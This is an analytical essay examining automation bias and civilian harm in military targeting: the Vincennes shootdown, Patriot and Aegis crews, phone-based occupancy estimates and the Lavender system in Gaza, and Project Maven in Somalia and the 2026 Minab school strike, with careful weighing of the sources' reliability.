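The F-14 label began with a real signal that the crew linked to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor selected Flight 655 on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. His separate IFF readout covered an area that did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, and he left that area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the ship's query, and that atmospheric conditions could have carried its reply unusually far. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed the label onto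 the large screen. The main Aegis system never linked the military code to Flight 655.

The altitude error arose differently. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as text on individual consoles. He received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting a descent, although the coordinator's own console should have shown a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also thought that someone might have confused altitude with range. The range was falling, so anyone who mistook "eleven, ten, nine" miles for thousands of feet would have believed that the aircraft was diving.

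The senior air-warfare officer passed the report to Captain Will Rogers without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown at once that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes, and the gunboats had taken up most of his attention. The 7,800 feet that several people remembered was the altitude of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

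Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated it as an unidentified aircraft that they had to assume was hostile.

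### Did the crew reject a correct machine output?

The Vincennes case now also serves as an example of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment*, a paper about an experiment with West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

Their source is an earlier report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) makes much the same claim and cites a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. The official investigation does not support the part about identification. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator on the ship had entered the track as "unknown-assumed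 enemy" soon after the aircraft took off, and nothing in the published data shows that Aegis ever displayed the word "airliner" or an equivalent label.

Aegis had correct data that pointed towards an airliner. The most useful was the steady climb, which contradicted the report of an attacking dive. The Mode III code was weaker evidence because military aircraft can also use that mode, and Iranian ones had done so. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the Aegis data, he "might not have engaged". This supports the more modest claim that the crew failed to use correct machine data that could have prevented the attack.

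Failing to use data is different from rejecting it. Rogers did not have the altitude on his large screen, and he normally left the text readouts to operators he considered better trained to read them. The coordinator seems to have misread or misreported his display, and there is no evidence that he distrusted it. The best support for Kahn and colleagues comes from the air-warfare officer, who testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He preferred human reports to the display, but he attributed this to confidence in his colleagues and did not say that he doubted Aegis.

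The F-14 label fits algorithm aversion even less well, because the crew gave a machine reading too much weight. The readout showed a real military code, and the crew treated it as proof about an aircraft that had not sent it. One operator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, but the crew kept the F-14 label. The crew therefore believed one machine output too readily and neglected another, so neither term describes the whole event.

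### Patriot and Aegis compared

CSET compares how the US Army organised people around Patriot with how the Navy organised them around Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without further human action. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and favoured their decisions over the system's. CSET concludes that the Army created a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that neither approach prevented disaster.

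In both services, people could stop the system from firing. A Patriot crew chose to launch the missile that killed the Tornado's crew, and CSET says that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person confirmed the attack. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, argues that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automatic. On the Vincennes, the machine did not recommend an attack. Rogers turned the firing key himself, after a superior had agreed by radio to the attack if the aircraft ignored warnings. The superior had been told that it was an F-14 and had no live data link to check this.

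The Vincennes crew had far more independent evidence available than the Patriot crew, who had a missile symbol, a silent transponder and a poor radio link. Besides the altitude readout, the Vincennes crew had the airline schedule in the control room, and the identification supervisor looked at it when Flight 655 first appeared. An officer who saw the aircraft climbing called out that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members took the aircraft for a civilian flight. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat, partly because it was not heading close to his ship and partly because of what he knew about F-14s.

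The investigators proposed almost opposite remedies. After Iraq, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty wanted the machine's data to reach the captain with less human handling. He recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and an IFF readout that would follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted exercises in which some drones flew like airliners. Crowe added that the display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

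The British inquiry recommended cockpit warnings in the Tornado for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each take-off, and in May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. Crist issued a letter of censure to the Vincennes's air-warfare officer for failing to verify what he told the captain, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice, so nobody on the ship was left with a formal penalty.

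Both crews were using equipment in conditions it was not mainly designed for. The Patriot's procedures suited mass missile attacks, and Fogarty noted that the Navy's tools for telling friend from enemy had been designed mostly for the open ocean, where a ship has more time and fewer airliners nearby. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both cases to argue that a gap between military users and software developers contributes to accidents. It also describes another Patriot failure, in which specialists knew that long continuous operation made the tracking less precise. They had written a patch but did not hurry to install it because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

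CSET's contrast between a trusting Army and a sceptical Navy also needs some qualification. One of its main sources for the Navy's attitude is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The manual warns sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells them that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come. A sailor who followed that advice could doubt the equipment and still fire at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

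## Gaza: estimating who is in a building from phone signals

In Gaza, the Israeli military used phone signals to estimate how many people were in a building at a given time, and officers relied on this occupancy estimate to forecast how many civilians a strike would kill. Patriot and Aegis crews had no such figure and had to infer from a label or a radar track how many people an aircraft might be carrying.

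The war began on 7 October 2023, when armed groups led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240. Six days later the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours, and it tracked phones to see who had left. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a command centre in Beer Sheva where officers showed reporters a large map of Gaza, divided into 620 sections coloured by how far their residents had evacuated. The officers said this information helped determine what the military could do in each section and which weapons it would use.

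The officers gave that demonstration openly, but most of what the public knows about how the numbers affected particular strikes comes from anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers. They have a reason to withhold their names, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, but outsiders cannot check who they are or what they saw.

### From phones to people

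Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis that draws on press reports, sets out the method. An automatic system estimated the number of active phones in each of the 620 sectors from the signals that reached cell towers. The military compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to work out what share of residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that the people in any particular building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

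estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (current activity ÷ pre-war activity)

If phone activity in a sector had fallen by half, a building that once housed ten people would count as housing five. According to Just Security, before bombing a home, the military did not typically watch it to see how many people were inside.

The Washington Post interviewed a soldier whose unit applied a version of this rule to about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit estimated how many people were in a district from the number of phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The calculation is a fixed rule that needs only multiplication and division, but machine learning may have supplied some of its inputs, because the Post also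 reports that image-recognition software analysed drone footage to help count the civilians in an area.

The formula can give the correct total for a sector even when its estimate for a particular house is badly wrong. In an invented example, a sector has 100 houses with ten people in each, and 500 active phones. When the fighting comes close, 90 families leave. The other ten stay, and each takes in a displaced family of ten from another part of Gaza. The sector now has 200 people and 100 active phones. Activity is 20% of its pre-war level, so the formula gives two people per house, or the correct total of 200. But 90 of the houses are empty, and the other ten hold 20 people each. A bomb on one of those ten would hit ten times as many people as the formula estimated.

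The military often chose a house because somebody was in it. If planners had chosen houses at random, they would usually have hit an empty one, and the errors would have cancelled out over many strikes. A tool called Where's Daddy? tracked phones and alerted operators when a person marked as a target entered a particular place, often the family home. In the example, such an alert would make it much less likely that the house was one of the 90 empty ones, so a planner should expect far more than two people. Neither Just Security nor the Post describes any such adjustment to the estimate.

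Just Security compares the method with the way Allied mathematicians estimated German tank production in the Second World War. They used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month, while the figure in intelligence reports was 1,400. German records later showed that the true figure was 245. An officer who had dismissed the mathematicians' estimate because it came from a formula would have made a serious mistake. But the serial numbers could only be used to estimate a total, not to find out how many tanks were in one barn. Phone data may likewise give a reasonable total for a sector, but the planner of a strike needs to know how many people are in one house.

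### Dead phones, children and old records

Even the total for a sector depends on people having working phones. Israel cut its power lines to Gaza, the territory's only power station ran out of fuel, and bombing damaged much of the telephone network. The system can't distinguish a phone with a flat battery from one whose owner has left. If half the remaining phones in the invented sector went dead, activity would fall to 10% and the formula would give one person per house, although nobody had moved. This error always lowers the estimate and is probably largest in the most heavily bombed districts, where the damage to power and phone networks is worst.

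Human Rights Watch concluded that location data from cell towers is too imprecise for such decisions and could lead commanders to believe wrongly that an area contained few or no civilians. It reached the same conclusion about Where's Daddy? in an accompanying news release, *Gaza* (2024). The imprecision arguably matters more for that tool, which has to place one phone in one house. An error of a few streets would often leave a phone in the right sector but could easily put it in the wrong home. Somebody else might also be carrying the phone, since people in a war often change phones or pass them on.

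Children without phones do not distort a comparison of current phone activity with pre-war activity as long as families leave together, because the children are missing from both figures. The comparison fails if the people who stay are less likely to carry phones, as elderly and disabled people may be. But the soldier who spoke to the Post described a different calculation, dividing a phone-based count by the number of residents. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for about 2.3 million people, or roughly 45 per 100 residents. If the unit counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would appear 45% full, and one where 55% of residents remained would get a green light. The unit may have corrected for this, but the soldier complained that the analysis took no account of children or of phones that were switched off.

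The count of pre-war residents may also have been wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, where the military had apparently left it by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the data listed population figures, population movements, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures matched a census that was ten years old. As Just Security points out, more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. A couple who had just married at the time of the census might have had four children by 2023, so the formula would start from two residents instead of six. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it, but the data closely resembled press descriptions of the evacuation monitor.

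The delay between an estimate and a strike could also cause errors, because people in Gaza moved repeatedly to find food or escape bombing. An estimate from the afternoon could be badly out of date by night if, for example, a family had returned home or taken in relatives from a building that had just been hit.

The formula's estimate is too high for any house that has emptied faster than its neighbours, or if residents leave after the estimate is made. But dead phones and unrecorded births make it too low, and strikes that depend on someone being at home tend to hit the houses where the formula underestimates the number of people most.

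### Areas recorded as empty

*Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reports that the military marked a neighbourhood "green" when it calculated that no more than 20% of the population remained. If it calculated that 80% had left, the system cut the expected casualties for every house by 80%, so a house where ten people had lived before the war was counted as holding two. Two anonymous intelligence sources told the outlets that in May they noticed the military was bombing homes and killing families while recording the homes as empty or nearly empty. One said that the whole area around his unit in Khan Younis was green and that people had plainly not left.

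That month a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, killing nine of her ten children and fatally injuring her husband. The military said that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. +972 does not report the estimate for that house, but it reports that the number of civilians killed in one bombed school was three times the number of people the military had estimated were there. The military had not replied to +972's request for comment by the time of publication.

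A sector marked green was not necessarily empty. Gaza's 2.3 million people were spread across 620 sectors, an average of about 3,700 each, so a green sector could still have more than 700 people in it. A family's death in a green sector therefore does not by itself prove that the sector's estimate was wrong. The sources' account is more serious because officers knew the houses were occupied and the military kept using the scaled-down figure. But the account comes from two people, covers a few weeks, and includes no error rate.

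The military could have calculated that rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that Israel's constant surveillance and reports from journalists and the health ministry made it fairly easy to verify the deaths from a particular strike. Yet Just Security reports that the military reviewed few strikes and rarely tried to count the civilians killed even in those reviews. According to press reports, American officers and people inside the Israeli military repeatedly warned senior commanders that the method was inaccurate.

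Just Security accepts that the military might have had a reasonable defence at the start of the war, when better information may not have been feasible and a rough figure was better than none, but finds this less convincing as a general excuse. Gaza is only about 25 miles long, and Israel had drones over all of it around the clock and could watch any building within minutes. The soldier who spoke to the Post said that without the software, the military might have telephoned people to see whether they were home, which would have taken far longer but given a better answer.

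### How many deaths the rules allowed

An estimate of how many people are in a building, whether two or 20, stops a strike only if it exceeds the number the rules permit. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials about those rules. According to GDN Online's summary of its report, the military gave mid-ranking officers authority, immediately after 7 October, to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers could now attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of having to wait until they were alone outside.

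Other sources give slightly different numbers. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), one anonymous officer put the early limit on civilian deaths for a strike on a junior fighter at 20, and another put it at 15. An officer identified as A. said that the limit was 20 for most of his service and was lowered only later. Another, identified as B., said that it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult" because a strike could not go ahead if the whole family was home, and that the military then raised it again. The investigation also reports that the military several times approved strikes on battalion and brigade commanders that officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for one high-level target.

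The limit and the occupancy rate together determine how large a building a planner can strike. A limit of 20 allows a strike on a house with up to 20 civilian residents if all of them are at home, while a limit of ten allows a strike on a building that had 50 residents before the war if the occupancy rate is 20%. A military can therefore tighten its limit and still approve strikes on larger buildings if it records the area as mostly evacuated. This is reasonable when the residents have left, but it makes the protection of civilians depend entirely on the phone data. Buildings whose estimates are too low are also more likely to pass the cut-off, as with the American method.

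A better estimate might have saved lives, depending on the limit in force. In the invented sector, an occupied house holds 20 people and the formula gives two. With a limit of 20, the planner could approve the strike even knowing the true number. If the limit were ten, a planner who knew the true number would have to cancel the strike or refer it to a higher commander, while one relying on the formula could go ahead. So the formula's errors probably mattered less in the first weeks, when the limit was highest, than after the military lowered it.

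The deaths in those first weeks fit this explanation. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the Times as reporting that Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period anywhere since its founding. But the count would be the same whether planners knowingly accepted 15 deaths or expected two, so it doesn't show whether permissive rules or bad estimates were responsible.

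### Lavender and the list of suspected fighters

A harm estimate also depends on who counts as a civilian. Lavender, a machine-learning system, scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military fed it data about known members, and the system looked for people with similar characteristics. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. A related system, the Gospel, identified buildings and other structures to attack.

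+972's account of Lavender comes from six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. Four of them said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and about two weeks into the war received permission to adopt the lists wholesale. Officers then no longer had to examine why the system had chosen someone. One officer, B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman's name suggested a mistake. He also said that approval required a separate check of expected civilian harm, so the 20 seconds covered only the target's identity.

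The quick check that a target was male could not catch the most likely errors. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a fighter's name or used his former phone. Nearly all of these people would pass the check. B. said the most common mistake happened when a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

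The 10% error rate is also less reliable than it sounds. If the sample had contained 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, which is precise enough, but the figure applied only to the score threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold, and the system then produced more police and civil defence workers. The added names had lower scores, so their error rate should have been higher than the sample's. A member of the team that trained the system also said that its examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers and Internal Security Ministry staff. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted many such people as correct.

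When the system labels a civilian as a fighter, that person is left out of the civilian count. Suppose a military bombs 100 houses and kills everyone inside, one marked man and five other people in each (the numbers are invented). It records 100 fighters and 500 civilians killed. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the true figures are 90 fighters and 510 civilians. The civilian total rises by only 2%, but ten of the houses contained no fighter, and the 60 people in them died for no military advantage. The formula that estimates occupants cannot detect these errors, even if it counts everyone correctly.

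The Post's sources describe a similar but less uniform loosening. Two people said that the military required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, and cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. But the Post reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. B.'s 20 seconds may therefore describe the fastest practice at the busiest time rather than a standard that every unit followed.

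The officers' accounts also differ about how long this lasted. The approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but another of +972's sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two and then stopped to save bombs. If both dates are exact, the mass bombing barely overlapped with the approved use of the lists. The officers could easily be wrong by a week when recalling a chaotic month, so it is impossible to say how many strikes followed a 20-second approval.

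### The military's replies and the dispute over the evidence

The Israeli military rejects most of this. According to Fortune (2024), it denies using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It told +972 that an analyst must independently examine every target, and that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each one. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". The military largely agrees with its critics, however, on the facts about the loosening of its rules. According to The Forward, it acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but said that its methods remained lawful, and it stressed that Hamas places itself among civilians.

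The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said in public. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool that finds new militants by their resemblance to known ones. He said the military had first used it in 2021 and that humans made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecture shows that such a tool existed, but not how carefully officers checked its output in October 2023.

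Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the military's account and the anonymous officers' account are compatible. On his reading, the military describes what the tools are for and how targeting should work, while the officers describe what people did under pressure. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He also uses the military's own figures, 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, to estimate a pace of 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each lawyer about 17 minutes per target if every target had received a legal review. He doubts that anyone could review strikes diligently at that rate.

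A former military lawyer named Cox replied that not every strike needs a lawyer's review, and that armies cannot provide one in large-scale fighting. He also objected to relying on unnamed sources, whose knowledge and motives nobody can check, and warned against treating reports based on them as fact. Two Israeli academics, Mimran and Gal Dahan, have defended the system in more detail. They say that the tools' recommendations are preliminary, and that more senior intelligence officers and lawyers examine each one and sometimes send it back. Mimran was more guarded when he later told the Post that the technology was a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

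The number of news reports makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Guardian's report on Lavender used the same sources as +972's, according to The Conversation, so the two count as one. The Post and Times investigations add much more. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, and the Times interviewed more than 100 people. Some of these people may also have spoken to +972. RUSI says nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

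The best-supported claims are that the military tracked evacuation by phone across 620 sectors and that it loosened its limits on civilian deaths. Officers demonstrated the tracking to reporters, and the military has partly acknowledged the looser limits. Several separate investigations, based mostly on anonymous sources, support the claim that the military adjusted its count of a building's residents by the evacuation rate in its sector. The 10% error rate, the 20-second approvals and the 37,000 names come from six officers who spoke to +972, and the finding that the military knowingly recorded occupied homes as empty comes from two officers.

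### Permissive rules or deference

If the anonymous officers' accounts are right, some of them trusted the machine. B. said that the checks shrank to a few seconds after the system kept "getting it right", which is how a good record usually breeds complacency. He preferred the system to human judgement because he thought it more reliable than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is a serious one, since grief and anger can also distort decisions, but it supports using a system to restrain soldiers. The system B. described let him approve a target after confirming only that a voice was male.

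Most of the evidence fits automation bias less well. The officers said they had orders to treat Lavender's output as if it were an order, and an officer who obeys a rule against checking may have no opinion of the software. Another source defended the short reviews as deliberate, saying that a junior fighter was not worth an analyst's time and that the military had accepted the resulting mistakes. The sources who described the occupancy estimates in 2025 thought the algorithms were terrible, and saw the scaled-down number as a way for the military to approve more strikes while still claiming to respect proportionality.

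Senior commanders may not have known that they were relying on a machine. According to the Post, the intelligence reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. A commander who doesn't know that a finding came from an algorithm cannot trust it more or less for that reason.

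RUSI blames the failures on human choices, though it accepts that automation bias probably contributed to the hurried reviews, along with fatigue and pressure to produce targets. +972's sources go further, saying that the mass killing of civilians resulted from the military's lenient policies and was not a mistake. Those policies, they say, included treating every member of Hamas's military wing as a target at home, accepting up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, and using unguided bombs on their houses to save more expensive bombs. People set these policies, and even a perfect occupancy estimate would not have reversed them.

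Software affected how often officers could apply civilian casualty limits. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel, once activated, produced 100 a day. A limit of 20 civilians per target would put at most 1,000 people at risk in a year at the old rate, while the same limit would put at most 2,000 at risk in a day at the new one. These figures are ceilings, not estimates of deaths, because many targets were tunnels or launchers with few people nearby.

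## Project Maven, from Somalia to the 2026 war with Iran

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding and selecting targets with AI. American forces had used it for more than eight years when they went to war with Iran in February 2026, but they rarely disclose which strikes it contributed to. Israeli officers have described how they used Lavender, whereas most of the public evidence about Maven comes from counts of the dead, one journalist's book and unnamed officials.

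### What Maven does

Maven has two main parts. The first is a set of computer vision models, which use machine learning to detect objects in images and video from drones and satellites. Shabibi (2026) describes them in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars. The second is the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir that puts drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen. Google was the project's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place.

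Staff can plan a strike on that screen by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system can suggest targets and help staff set priorities and work out details such as fuel and munitions. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, places Maven in the middle of the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps that lead to an attack. Intelligence about possible targets goes in first, and the later stages of review follow. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

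The collateral damage estimate comes in the later stages, because an analyst has to know the target and the weapon before calculating how far the blast would reach. The calculation follows fixed rules and has its own software. It is unclear whether Maven now runs the calculation, imports the result or leaves it to other staff. In any case, the estimate depends on the target list being correct.

Semafor reports that the Maven Smart System also uses large language models (the machine-learning systems behind chatbots), such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Albergotti writes that they are still a long way from being able to make targeting decisions themselves, although Palantir expects their role to grow. The reporting relies mostly on unnamed sources and does not establish whether any language model produces casualty estimates. But a summary could affect an estimate even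 if it contains no numbers. If a long file on a building mentions a new playground once and the summary leaves it out, the analyst has no reason to ask whether children are there.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the Pentagon introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia it went to Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. In November 2026 Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before its arrival there with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per 100 strikes follow:

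| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

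The Intercept acknowledges that Maven was not the only change. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors.

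The timing suggests that the new rules explain much of the rise in strikes. Space Daily's 2019 article *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* cites Amnesty International's finding that the surge began in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. American forces carried out 34 strikes between Trump's declaration and the end of that year, a rate of about 45 a year. In 2018, with both the looser rules and Maven, they carried out 47, so the pace hardly changed in Maven's first year. It jumped in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. That would fit The Intercept's point that Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, but the jump came more than a year after the software arrived.

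The looser rules could also explain why each strike became deadlier, since commanders no longer needed near certainty that civilians were safe. Chance could explain the increase too. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly a quarter of the time. A fairer test would leave out the period before April 2017 and compare harm per strike under the looser rules with and without Maven.

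A single incident can also shift the totals considerably. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a drone strike in the village of Illimey that allegedly killed five civilians in early December 2017, on the border between the two periods. The US military's Africa Command released no official record of a strike on that date. Minimum deaths rose 3.2-fold in the published figures. Moving those five deaths to the other period would reduce the increase to 2.5-fold if Airwars counted them in the later period, or raise it to 4.2-fold if it counted them in the earlier one.

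The totals also seem to include some weakly supported reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that the American military has confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. The lower figure covers more than 18 years but is less than the 104 deaths the comparison gives for four years.

The comparison therefore does not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, nor does it support the claim that Maven made them safer. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but The Intercept found no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

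The early software may not have been accurate enough to help much. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson writes that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. Operators might have followed the mistakes of such an unreliable detector or learned to ignore it.

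### The vehicle at Barisha

Manson's book also links Maven to an attack during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat.

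Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is about who was in it, which software that only recognises vehicles cannot determine. No one can show that the commander relied too much on the alert without knowing what else he saw. The car might have seemed to be driving towards his troops, and he might have attacked just as quickly if a human observer had spotted it. No collateral damage estimate for the attack is public.

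Lewis and Ilachinski proposed similar alerts to make operators stop and look again. At Barisha, according to Manson's account, the alert came before an attack on the newcomers. Whether detection protects or endangers people depends largely on what the crew has to do next. With the same software, a rule requiring someone to identify the occupants before attacking might have led to a different result.

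### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also gives more than 150 in its account of a United Nations investigation. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168.

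The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It based this on the Minab strike and on another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. It found that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and it considered this worse than negligence. The mission's findings are not binding.

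The Pentagon began its own investigation in March. In July, members of Congress pressed it to publish the results, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. That month CNN also reported a delay in a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials involved in the investigation were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing a later Bloomberg report, says advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff that the Pentagon's report would not come out until after 3 November at the earliest. The findings that follow therefore come from unnamed officials, not a published report.

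The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

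Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the pitch and markings that were visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these details, or the reviewers may have missed them.

A collateral damage estimate would have offered little protection, because the American method normally excludes people inside a target listed as purely military. No estimate for the strike is public, but one that correctly predicted casualties in the neighbouring buildings could have been low even with the target full of children.

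### Whether people or AI made the error

Albergotti, writing in March, blamed people rather than AI. Former military officials and others familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told him that Minab would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts had failed to notice the changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database.

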